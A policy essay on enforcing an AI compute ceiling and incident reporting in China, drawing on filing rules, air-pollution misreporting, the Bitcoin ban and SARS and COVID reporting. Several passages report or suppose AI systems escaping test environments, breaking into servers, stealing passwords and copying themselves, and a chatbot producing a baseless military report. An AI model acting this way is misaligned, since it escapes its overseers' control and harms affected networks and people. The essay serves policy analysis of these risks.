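The Chinese state can watch its AI companies, give them orders and jail people who disobey. These powers help enforce an AI agreement only when a company breaks a compute ceiling without Beijing's knowledge, not when Beijing orders or quietly allows the training run.

Beijing has had mixed success against companies that cheat on their own initiative. Its regulators see a lot of the AI products the public uses but very little of how developers made them.

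### What a developer has to file

A developer that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to make two filings with the CAC. In the ChinaTalk newsletter article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise reconstructed both procedures from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024.

The algorithm filing dates from March 2022, when China began to regulate recommendation algorithms, the software that picks a user's next video or news item. The filing is largely a formality, since the company has until ten working days after launching a service to submit it. The company reports what the service does, what type of algorithm it uses and how the company assesses that algorithm.

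The filing for generative models is much harder. Its legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in July 2023. The measures only repeat the older duties to assess security and file the algorithm, but regulators added a second procedure. The company submits a report on its own safety tests, its service agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens accounts for the provincial branch of the CAC so that officials can try the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, still describe a "dual filing" requirement.

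Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported that lawyers had observed many firms merely registering their assessments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, at least for products aimed at the public. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, since it can always change the model and try again, but some companies may keep doing so for a long time.

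The tests are mostly about content. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect in November 2025. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, at least 90% of a model's answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions it is not supposed to answer. The AI company must also check samples of its training data. An earlier version of the requirements named more than 30 risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These included biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, which also worry regulators elsewhere. That version also set rules for answering questions about China's political system and history.

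The number of filings has grown quickly. By August 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 models. Its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, plus 955 applications that run on someone else's filed model. The agency accepted 133 new services in September and October, more than two a day. One of the lawyers had said in 2024 that the agency was already struggling to keep up.

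### What the filings leave out

Suppose the laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model with three times the permitted compute. If it uses the model only for its own research, it doesn't have to file, because the rules apply to services for the public in China. It could also use the large model's answers to train a smaller one and file only that. Or it could launch abroad first, as Bit Wise suggested some companies might do while they waited for approval at home. In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, only about 45% of which had completed the filing. Academic institutions had built 60 of them and may never have meant to put them online.

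Even when a company files its largest model, it files after training, so an official who discovered a breach from the filing would be too late to prevent it. None of the five attachments to the filing is a record of chips, electricity or operations.

Article 19 of the Interim Measures gives officials a legal basis to ask for more. It requires providers under inspection to explain the source, size and type of their training data and how their algorithms work. An official who knew the size of the data and the number of parameters could estimate the training compute with a single multiplication. But the duty applies only to providers of services offered to the public, and nothing the CAC has published suggests that it makes this estimate. Beijing also has no routine way to learn of a training run that nobody has disclosed.

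### From content to loss of control

Chinese regulators have started to write about the dangers a compute ceiling would be meant to address. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces this change through successive editions of a safety framework published under the CAC's guidance. The 2024 edition raised the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. A third edition, published in September 2026, covers autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement (AI that upgrades itself), according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

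These frameworks are guidance, and ignoring them is not in itself illegal. Officials have been more specific about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final decision. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes a commitment to stronger monitoring of AI risks, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* notes, but the clause is general.

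Two drafts would bring Beijing closer to having the information needed for a ceiling. In October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list, EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports. These include leading foundation models and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). To decide which models need an export licence, officials would have to find out which ones are the strongest and what they run on. The purpose would be to keep technology in the country, but the information would also be useful for a treaty. In November officials described a planned law that would cover data, algorithms and computing power, from development to use, according to AiSeek's *China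 prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The reports gave no timetable. If the law required companies to report large training runs, it would fill the biggest gap in the present system.

The Party's own language has also become stronger. On 16 November its theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) under the byline Qing Yuan. The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop unexpected goals, which might even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cites Sheehan's view that no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject. He adds that some may take the essay as the journal's own opinion, and that it does not call for a slowdown.

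The proposals in *Qiushi* are much milder than its description of the problem. A follow-up on the journal's website on 27 November recommended starting with "low-sensitivity" cooperation, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. A ceiling with inspections would be among the most sensitive forms of cooperation. The follow-up also defended each state's right to choose how it regulates and opposed imposing a single approach on everyone. In July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, another commentary on the site treated loss of control as a real risk and blamed America's light regulation for the incident.

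It is hard to know how much of this Beijing believes, but the essay matters for enforcement at home because Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn what their superiors care about. They are also getting the opposite message, and that one comes with investment. China's latest Five-Year Plan makes AI adoption a main development strategy, and The News International reports that local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. jacquesthibs notes that Zhipu, a leading Beijing developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to the self-improvement that the framework lists as a danger.

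### How bad news travels up

Beijing governs through provinces, cities and counties, and it promotes the officials who run them partly on results. Those officials also supply many of the figures used to judge their results. In VoxDev's podcast *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020), the economist Guojun He discusses how rewarding performance can push people both to work harder and to cheat. Talgatova (2026) notes in *Information Control in Autocracies*, a review of the research, that dictators need credible information about both their elites and their public to stay in power. Punishing bad news makes that information harder to get.

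The best measurement of this problem in China comes from air pollution data. City governments used to report their own readings of PM10, a category of fine dust, while Beijing set them targets for cleaner air. The central government then introduced automatic monitoring, which left local staff much less room to alter the numbers. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used the switch to measure how much local staff had been altering the earlier readings.

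The researchers used news reports to establish the exact date of the switch in 123 cities, which had 654 monitoring stations between them. They then compared reported pollution just before and just after that date, a method called regression discontinuity. Actual pollution should not jump on the day a new machine starts up, so a sudden jump in the readings points to a change in the reporting. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed up. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) gives the average jump as 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 30% of the average level after the switch. Estimates for single cities are noisy, but more than 70% of them were positive, and 33 of the positive ones were statistically significant. The misreporting was therefore too widespread to have been the work of a few rogue mayors.

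Another finding is that under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in cities where the air was actually dirtier, so officials seem to have concealed more where they had more to hide. New instruments might read higher than old ones even if nobody had cheated, but that would not easily explain this pattern. People in these cities also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the switch, which suggests that the old figures had misled them.

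The study suggests that meters would be a more reliable basis for an AI agreement than self-reporting. China's camera networks and real-name registration did not stop city governments from misreporting air pollution. The central government wanted accurate figures, so it installed machines that took the measurements out of the hands of the officials they embarrassed, and this worked. It could monitor compute in a similar way by reading the power meters of large data centres directly, or by requiring logs from the operators.

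Some local officials still tampered with the readings. In 2017 a court in Xi'an jailed environmental officials who had stuffed cotton yarn into a monitoring station's air intakes to filter out the dust. Smog is also easier to regulate than compute in one respect, because everyone can see it, while a passer-by can't tell whether a data centre is over the limit. The American embassy in Beijing had also been publishing readings from its own monitor since 2008, which made the official figures hard to believe on bad days.

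### The order to stop mining

In 2021 Beijing tried to shut down Bitcoin mining, a form of large-scale computing. Miners run specialised machines that make huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the network pays whoever finds an answer. The machines use a lot of electricity, and for years most of them were in China, near cheap coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and hydropower in Sichuan.

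On 21 May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. Inner Mongolia had already opened a hotline for reporting Bitcoin mines. Other provinces followed within weeks, and in June Sichuan gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected mining projects. In September the central government confirmed the ban nationwide and told local authorities to find and close any remaining mines.

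The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, estimates that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from about 75% in September 2019 to 44% in May 2021. It put the share at zero for July and August 2021, just after the crackdown, but at 22% in September and still about 21% in January 2022.

The zero was almost certainly wrong, because nobody could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining capacity in a month under a ban. Miners combine their efforts in groups called pools, and a few pools tell Cambridge where their members' internet connections appear to be. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a server abroad is therefore counted as being abroad. Cambridge thought that many miners had hidden their locations this way after the ban and had grown less careful over time. The cooperating pools also handled less than half of the world's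 mining and had strong links to China, so China's earlier shares may be too high.

The size of the whole Bitcoin network is a better check, because anyone can estimate it from how fast the puzzles get solved. It fell by about half between mid-May and early July 2021, so most of the Chinese industry did switch off. The network was still smaller in September than in May, so if China's share fell from 44% to 22%, mining there shrank by more than half. That is an impressive reduction in four months, but China was still one of the world's largest mining countries.

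The case of Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, shows how the remainder could survive. Xiao had brought in a company that ran more than 100,000 mining machines and at its height used about a tenth of the city's electricity. According to Chinese investigators, he had officials invent statistical reports and reclassify the power use to conceal what the company was doing. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. Beijing caught him, and the sentence must have frightened others, but the city's most senior Party official had hidden the company's electricity use for several years.

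Large training runs would be easier to police than cryptocurrency mining in one respect. Miners can scatter their machines across many small sites, while a run near the compute ceiling needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, usually in a big building. Most other differences make a compute ceiling harder to enforce. Mining machines can only mine, so an inspector who finds one has found a violation, whereas an AI data centre is legal and can use the same chips to serve customers or train a forbidden model. Mining can also be detected online, because the machines have to stay in contact with their pool. In late 2021 regulators in Jiangsu province traced thousands of internet addresses that were mining, about a fifth of which belonged to public institutions and state-owned bodies. A training run inside one building need not send any such signal.

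Beijing also wanted to end cryptocurrency mining, which it saw as a waste of power and a way to move money out of the country, and it had little to lose by closing the mines. By contrast, it is spending heavily to build a frontier AI industry. A ceiling on AI training would also leave less room for failure. Closing more than half of the mines was a success by most standards, but a single training run above the ceiling could be enough to make it fail.

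### A Western treaty plan in Chinese conditions

The treaty design in *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, takes too little account of this. The plan's first phase is a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. Governments would ban AI that improves other AI and AI that can escape its surroundings, and would license models above a certain size. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would enforce these rules. They could stop training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies.

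A critique of the plan based on Chinese politics starts by noting that no Chinese regulator has that independence. Under pressure from ministries, cities and favoured companies, a regulator might let one under-reported run pass and then another, until a laboratory was well past the limit. One of the critique's examples is Ant Group, a Hangzhou payments company whose share offering regulators halted in November 2020, two days before trading was due to start. The case shows that politics drives regulation in China, but also that one of the country's richest companies could not resist once the leadership had decided.

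The critique recommends dropping the demand for independence and asking instead for competence, transparency and outside supervision, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where Party-led agencies work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is sensible advice about domestic regulators, but the nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian plants to offer for inspection. The arrangement shows that Chinese regulators can work with foreign inspectors to a high technical standard, but those inspectors have never had to establish that China isn't hiding a plant.

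If a laboratory becomes the pride of its city, local officials may protect it by helping it shape its safety assessments and delay inspections. The critique cites the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong disabled monitors to protect their factories and stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. It therefore recommends central control, which the air study supports. It also recommends international training and equipment for local agencies, which would let outsiders see what those agencies do without accusing them of anything. The training programme is a clever diplomatic approach, but Chinese security officials would presumably recognise its purpose.

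Companies might also evade the rules without official help. In the critique's scenario, a laboratory trains several models that each stay below the threshold, partly on smuggled chips, and then merges them into a much stronger one. As evidence that nobody inside a Chinese company would try to stop this, the critique cites Pinduoduo, a shopping company whose app exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect data and interfere with rivals. The comparison is fair up to a point, but outside security researchers caught Pinduoduo by taking apart an app that anyone could download, and they could not do that to a model the company never released. The critique also notes that developers are getting more capability from less training compute, and from extra compute when the model is in use, which would weaken a compute ceiling in any country.

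The critique proposes technical records of training, checks in the chips, and a role for the Party committees inside companies. The committees may be the most interesting remedy because they already exist and report to someone other than the chief executive. The critique cites research linking greater involvement by Party members to better transparency in food safety regulation. But a committee secretary would need a reason to report a forbidden training run, since the company's success also reflects well on the committee.

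All of these remedies assume that the leadership wants the treaty to work, and the critique's last concern is that the leadership might stop wanting that. China still depends on foreign chips, which gives it a reason to keep to an agreement that protects its access to them. That reason weakens once China can make enough good chips itself, so the critique suggests replacing it with trade penalties, access to the safest advanced models and a share in the profits of AI. These incentives belong with the bargains discussed earlier and are only as credible as the government offering them. They also conflict with the other remedies, because more Party control over laboratories would make it harder for a company to defect from the treaty but easier for the state to do so.

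### When Beijing is the one cheating

If the leadership decided to break a ceiling, the filing system would not stop it, because the officials who receive the filings answer to the leadership. The CAC could accept a false declaration, stamp it and pass it on to Washington. The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed the kind of independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has called for. Chinese standards do let developers hire third parties to assess safety, and they envisage outside researchers testing open models. These outsiders could find a dangerous product, but they would have no way of finding a programme that the state had told everyone involved to deny.

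Better policing at home would therefore make any remaining violation more likely to be the state's own. Suppose that in a given year there is a 20% chance that some Chinese company tries on its own to exceed the ceiling, and a 5% chance that the state does, and that the two never coincide. Without any policing, the chance of a violation is 25%, and companies commit four violations in five. If Beijing stops nine out of ten company attempts, the total falls to 7%. That is a large gain in safety, and other governments would be foolish to dismiss it, but the state would then be behind five violations in seven. Better control over companies would also make it less plausible that a large run took place without Beijing's knowledge.

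In practice the two cases can be hard to separate. Xiao Yi was a Party official who deceived the Party. A foreign government that found a similar arrangement around an AI data centre could reasonably call it a violation by the state, and Beijing could reasonably say it was the victim. A ministry or a military unit might also run a project without telling the foreign ministry.

One way to tell the cases apart is to see what Beijing does once it knows. Analysts disagree about how well it would cope with an emergency. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that Beijing's central authority over infrastructure may leave it better placed than Washington to respond to an AI disaster, while Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thought neither government looked prepared for a real loss of control, according to The News International. But closing a building at a known address is much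 simpler, and Sichuan closed 26 suspected projects in two days. If Washington gave Beijing the location of an undeclared run and the machines were still drawing power a month later, ignorance would no longer explain Beijing's failure to act. This test would require Washington to reveal what it knew, and perhaps how it had found out.

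## Reporting accidents promptly to other countries

After an AI accident, the government of the country where it happened will usually know first and have to decide whether to tell anyone. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is based on trust and depends entirely on that decision. A warning that comes a week late may be useless. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, would judge the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to start a conflict by mistake.

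China's record of reporting disease outbreaks is the best guide to how it would use the channel. That record is mixed, and comparing outbreaks shows where warnings are held up.

### From the laboratory to the other government

An AI agent being tested in Hangzhou might escape its test environment on a Friday night, steal some passwords and start running copies of itself on rented servers in Singapore and Virginia. Before the Chinese government could tell the US government, an engineer would have to notice the escape and realise it was more than a bug. The company would have to tell the provincial office of the CAC, which might jeopardise its next product launch. The provincial office would have to tell the central government, where the CAC, the police, the MSS and the foreign ministry would need to agree on what to say and get a senior official to approve it. Finally, a US official would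 have to understand the message and believe it.

If each of these five steps independently had an 80% chance of succeeding in time, a figure made up for illustration, the warning would get through about 33% of the time. A warning can fail to get through even if most of the people involved are honest.

Fear of blame hinders reporting most at the lowest level, where people know what went wrong and may be responsible for it. Censorship makes it harder for them to recognise the problem, because engineers who can't discuss a strange failure online may not learn that another laboratory has seen the same thing. At the top, the need for approval delays reports. Lonergan notes that China sees AI's risks partly as risks to the Party's security, so senior officials may treat an embarrassing accident as a political problem first.

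American officials could fail at the same steps. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, retells a CNN report about an incident during the war with Iran in the spring of 2026. US special operations intelligence staff used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Beijing would have wanted to know. When reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the story in September, its spokesperson said he was not aware of the matter.

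### SARS and the rules that followed

In November 2002, people in Guangdong province began falling ill with an unknown pneumonia, later named SARS. In late January, experts sent the provincial health bureau a report on it marked top secret. According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, the report lay unopened for three days because nobody authorized to read it was available. Chinese rules at the time treated an outbreak of infectious disease as a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so hospitals elsewhere got little warning.

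The World Health Organization (WHO) heard rumours of the SARS outbreak on 10 February 2003 and asked China about them. China reported about 300 cases and five deaths the next day, almost three months after the first known patient fell ill. Later that month a doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

The concealment continued in the capital. In early April the health minister said that Beijing had only 12 cases, but military hospitals were treating many more and had not reported them to the city. A retired army surgeon revealed the unreported cases. On 20 April the leadership dismissed the minister and the mayor, and Beijing's official count rose from 37 to 339. SARS eventually infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774.

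China then spent heavily on faster reporting. From 2004, hospitals entered cases of listed diseases directly into a national online database, bypassing local officials much as the automatic air monitors later did. Chinese health officials said the average time to report a case fell from five days to four hours.

WHO's members also rewrote their rules. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, in force since 2007, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, or it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. For a few diseases, including SARS and any new type of human influenza, governments must report even a single case. WHO can also act on rumours and ask a government to respond to them within 24 hours.

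The rules include no penalties, and the 24-hour deadline begins only once the national authorities have assessed the event. They are supposed to assess urgent reports within 48 hours of receiving them, so a hospital director or mayor who withholds a report can delay the warning for weeks without putting the government in breach of either deadline.

The reforms seemed to work in 2013. On 31 March China notified WHO of three people infected with H7N9, a bird flu virus that nobody had found in humans before. It shared the virus's genetic sequence through an international database the same day, and within days foreign laboratories were using the sequence to make vaccine candidates. WHO praised China's openness. The first known patient had fallen ill 40 days before the notification, but much of that time seems to have been spent identifying the virus, since the national laboratory had confirmed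 it only about two days before the announcement.

H7N9 was an easy case in some ways, because new types of influenza were on the list for automatic notification, the virus came from poultry, and it rarely passed between people. Still, the same party-state with the same censors reported it quickly, so information control does not always stop a warning. It appears to help prompt reporting a lot when the duty to report is specific and the news embarrasses nobody in particular.

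### Wuhan, December 2019 and January 2020

On 27 December 2019 a doctor in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia to district health officials. By then a commercial laboratory in Guangzhou had found signs of a new coronavirus in a patient's sample. China had built its reporting system to catch outbreaks early, but *The New York Times* later reported that hospitals had deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the national system. The city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices on 30 December. The notices leaked online within hours, and police later reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues.

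On 31 December the commission announced 27 cases on its website. WHO learned of the outbreak from this announcement and from a post on a disease-tracking service, and on 1 January it asked China for information. China replied on 3 January, by which time there were 44 cases. China says it began regularly updating WHO and the United States that day.

China disclosed this outbreak faster than H7N9, measured from the first known illness in the second week of December. It was much slower to release what its scientists learned next. On 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission and to hand over or destroy their samples. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced the whole genome the day before. A researcher in Beijing had submitted a nearly complete sequence to an American database on 28 December, according to documents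 that a US congressional committee released in 2024. The database's staff asked for missing details, got no reply and never published the sequence.

A team in Shanghai finally published the genome on 11 January through an Australian colleague, without official permission. The authorities closed the team's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Chinese agencies then shared their own sequences with WHO.

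On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. Documents obtained by the Associated Press show that he also thought the clusters of cases suggested the virus could spread between people. In public, officials still called the risk of sustained spread low. Wuhan's official case count stayed at 41 from 11 to 16 January, while the province held its annual political meetings. The government confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and it locked down Wuhan three days later.

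| Information | Known to people in China | Available abroad | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cluster of unexplained pneumonia | 27 December | 31 December | 4 days |
| The full genome | 2 January | 11 January | 9 days |
| Likely spread between people | 14 January | 20 January | 6 days |

These are minimum delays, because some people knew earlier. Wuhan's mayor gave one explanation on state television on 27 January, saying that a local government could release such information only after authorisation. He was defending himself, but his account fits what happened in 2003.

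The harm caused by the delay is harder to establish. Shengjie Lai and colleagues at the University of Southampton estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its controls a week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had done so three weeks earlier. But those figures estimate the effect of acting sooner, and a government can receive a warning without acting on it. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, and an independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 found that many countries then wasted February. An earlier warning might therefore have saved fewer lives abroad than the estimates for China imply.

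Whether the virus came from an animal market or a laboratory, officials withheld information about the outbreak, and the delays in the table are the same. If it came from a laboratory, some officials may have had more to hide.

### The data behind the warning

China has been less forthcoming in answering the questions that other governments ask after a warning. In January 2021 an international team convened by WHO travelled to Wuhan to study the origins of the virus with Chinese scientists. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said the team had asked for raw, anonymised data on 174 patients from December 2019 and received only a summary. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, said the visitors had seen the data but could not copy it or take it away, for privacy reasons. Another member, Peter Daszak, whose organisation had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, praised the team's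 access.

These accounts are less contradictory than they sound. Investigators who look at a table on somebody else's screen can confirm that it exists and perhaps spot an odd entry, but they can't rerun the analysis or check it against other records, which they need to do if they doubt the summary. China rejected WHO's proposal for a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

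WHO later set up a standing group of outside scientists to continue the work. In June 2025 the group reported that most of the available evidence pointed to spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident. Five and a half years after the outbreak, China had still not supplied data that could have helped clear or incriminate it: hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on research and safety conditions at the city's laboratories.

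An AI accident would produce the same kind of dispute. If Beijing reported that an agent had escaped because of a faulty password system, American engineers would want the agent's logs to see whether their own models could escape the same way. The logs could also reveal how the Chinese model worked, which would give Beijing a legitimate reason to refuse, but one it could also use as a pretext.

### Calls that nobody answers

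The United States and China already have emergency phone lines. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists the failures of these lines. Calls on the hotline between the two capitals went unanswered after the Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999 and the mid-air collision of 2001. The separate line between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China left it unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again during the balloon incident of 2023.

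On 4 February 2023, right after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had used force against a civilian airship and so had not created a suitable atmosphere for talks. Beijing was showing its displeasure, but it may also not have agreed yet on what to say. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

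Those calls came after hostile encounters, and the Americans wanted China to explain itself. On the new channel, the caller would more often be the side that had the accident, which has its own reasons to give its account first. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for this purpose. According to AsiaOne, either government could use it to explain that its AI had malfunctioned or acted without orders, or to say that it did not yet know what had happened, before anyone mistook the event for an attack. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

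Karson and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts by governments to other channels and put civilian agencies in charge, because military ties tend to be cut first when countries quarrel. This is sensible, but at first officials may not know which kind of incident they are dealing with. An escaped AI agent from Hangzhou that broke into an American hospital's servers would look very much like a Chinese cyberattack. A 2024 Lawfare article describes a hypothetical American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The United States would need to say quickly that the drone's actions were unintended, and it couldn't do so through a call that needed 48 hours' notice.

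### Fast reports that stay in China

China's cybersecurity rules show that incidents can be reported quickly. Since November 2025, ordinary network operators have had four hours to report a relatively serious incident to the provincial CAC. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. For the two most serious categories, the provincial CAC must alert the national CAC within another hour. The rules define the categories by measurable harm. An incident is relatively serious if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

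A report of a grave incident in Hangzhou could therefore reach Beijing within five hours. If the leadership then took three days to approve a message, more than 90% of the delay would come after that report arrived. However, these duties might not apply if the Hangzhou agent did its damage on servers abroad, because the thresholds are mostly based on harm to Chinese networks and people.

American domestic deadlines are relaxed by comparison. A California law gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Karson and Koh consider AI incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries.

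China's rules on software flaws show how information can reach the government quickly without reaching other countries. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or individual other than the maker of the affected product. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry's database passed reports of flaws to other agencies, including the MSS, which could use the flaws to break into foreign systems before the makers had fixed them.

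In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that runs on servers around the world. Alibaba reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, which is standard practice and was allowed under Chinese rules. China's industry ministry learned of the flaw from others about two weeks later and suspended a cooperation agreement with Alibaba Cloud for six months. The ministry objected to Alibaba's failure to report the flaw in China, but other companies could easily have concluded that it is safer to tell the Chinese government first and let it decide what to tell foreigners.

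### What the channel would need

The two governments would first have to decide what to report. Wang cites CLTR, a British research organisation that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI slipping out of human control by August 2026, 306 of them in July. A channel that carried all of them would soon overwhelm its users with trivial reports. Karson and Koh limit it to events that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response, which would keep reports rare enough for people to pay attention. But their definition could exclude an agent that escaped and did no damage, even though another laboratory could learn a lot from that case.

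A short list of events that must always be reported would fill the gap, as the named diseases do in the International Health Regulations. It might include the theft of a frontier model, a model copying itself outside its developer's control, and an AI agent entering another country's critical infrastructure. The reporting deadline should run from when a company first informs any official. If it runs from when the government finishes its assessment, officials who prefer not to know can delay the warning indefinitely by leaving the assessment unfinished.

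The next problem is who may send the alert. Karson and Koh suggest that the Chinese foreign ministry and the CAC run China's end of the channel, partly because the CAC could pass messages to technical experts without first sending them up the political chain. If Freeman is right about how the system works, no CAC official would dare do this without prior permission. China's leaders would therefore have to approve a standard first message in advance, containing little more than the time, the type of incident, the affected networks and a contact. A duty officer could then send it within hours and leave the harder decisions about causes and blame for later. The United States would need a duty officer too. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes.

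Governments also need to expect less harm from reporting an accident than from hiding it. In November 2021 South Africa promptly told the world about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. If admitting an AI accident does a government 5 units of harm and getting caught hiding it does 20, a government that considers only these harms will report when it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. If the other side uses the admission to justify new sanctions and the harm from reporting rises to 10, the threshold becomes 50%. The US government could help by promising not to base export controls or blacklists on anything it learns through the reporting channel, although the Chinese government may doubt that promise.

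Both sides should regularly use the line to discuss minor failures, so that officials can practise and learn each other's vocabulary before a serious accident. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that talks can show whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if nobody trusts its promises. Routine use would also be a crude check on honesty. If Beijing sent nothing for a year while Chinese companies ran millions of agents, Washington could reasonably suspect that Beijing was not reporting failures as agreed.

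Some people in Beijing seem to want firmer rules than Washington does. In an article that appeared on Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, the account tied to China's state broadcaster, called for the incident channel to include agreement on which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen when a side fails to report. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Penalties for failing to report are therefore unlikely soon.

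A right to ask questions would be easier to accept and may be more useful. In 2003 and again in 2020, WHO found unofficial signs of an outbreak, and China confirmed it within a few days of being asked. Under a similar rule for AI, an American official who saw unusual traffic from servers in Hangzhou could send a query, and Beijing would have 24 hours to answer, even if only to say that it was investigating. This would work only for accidents that leave traces abroad. If a model evaded its safeguards but stayed on the company's own systems, Washington would not know to ask, and the only evidence might be in the company's records.

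## Secrecy law and foreign access to company records

A laboratory in Hangzhou could support its claim to have kept to a compute ceiling by sharing its training logs, but Chinese law would probably stop it from sending them to Washington without official permission. The main laws are the State Secrets Law, the Data Security Law and the Securities Law. All three let Chinese officials grant permission or refuse it on broad grounds. In 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges, officials gave American audit inspectors access they had refused for more than a decade.

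### What counts as a state secret

China's legislature revised the State Secrets Law in February 2024, for the second time since 1988. Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) lists seven categories of secret. Some, such as defence and diplomacy, are what any country would protect. Others are "secrets concerning science and technology", secrets about economic and social development, and anything else the national secrecy administration decides to add. Information in these categories counts as a state secret if leaking it may harm China's security or interests. The revision kept the original definition of a state secret, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024).

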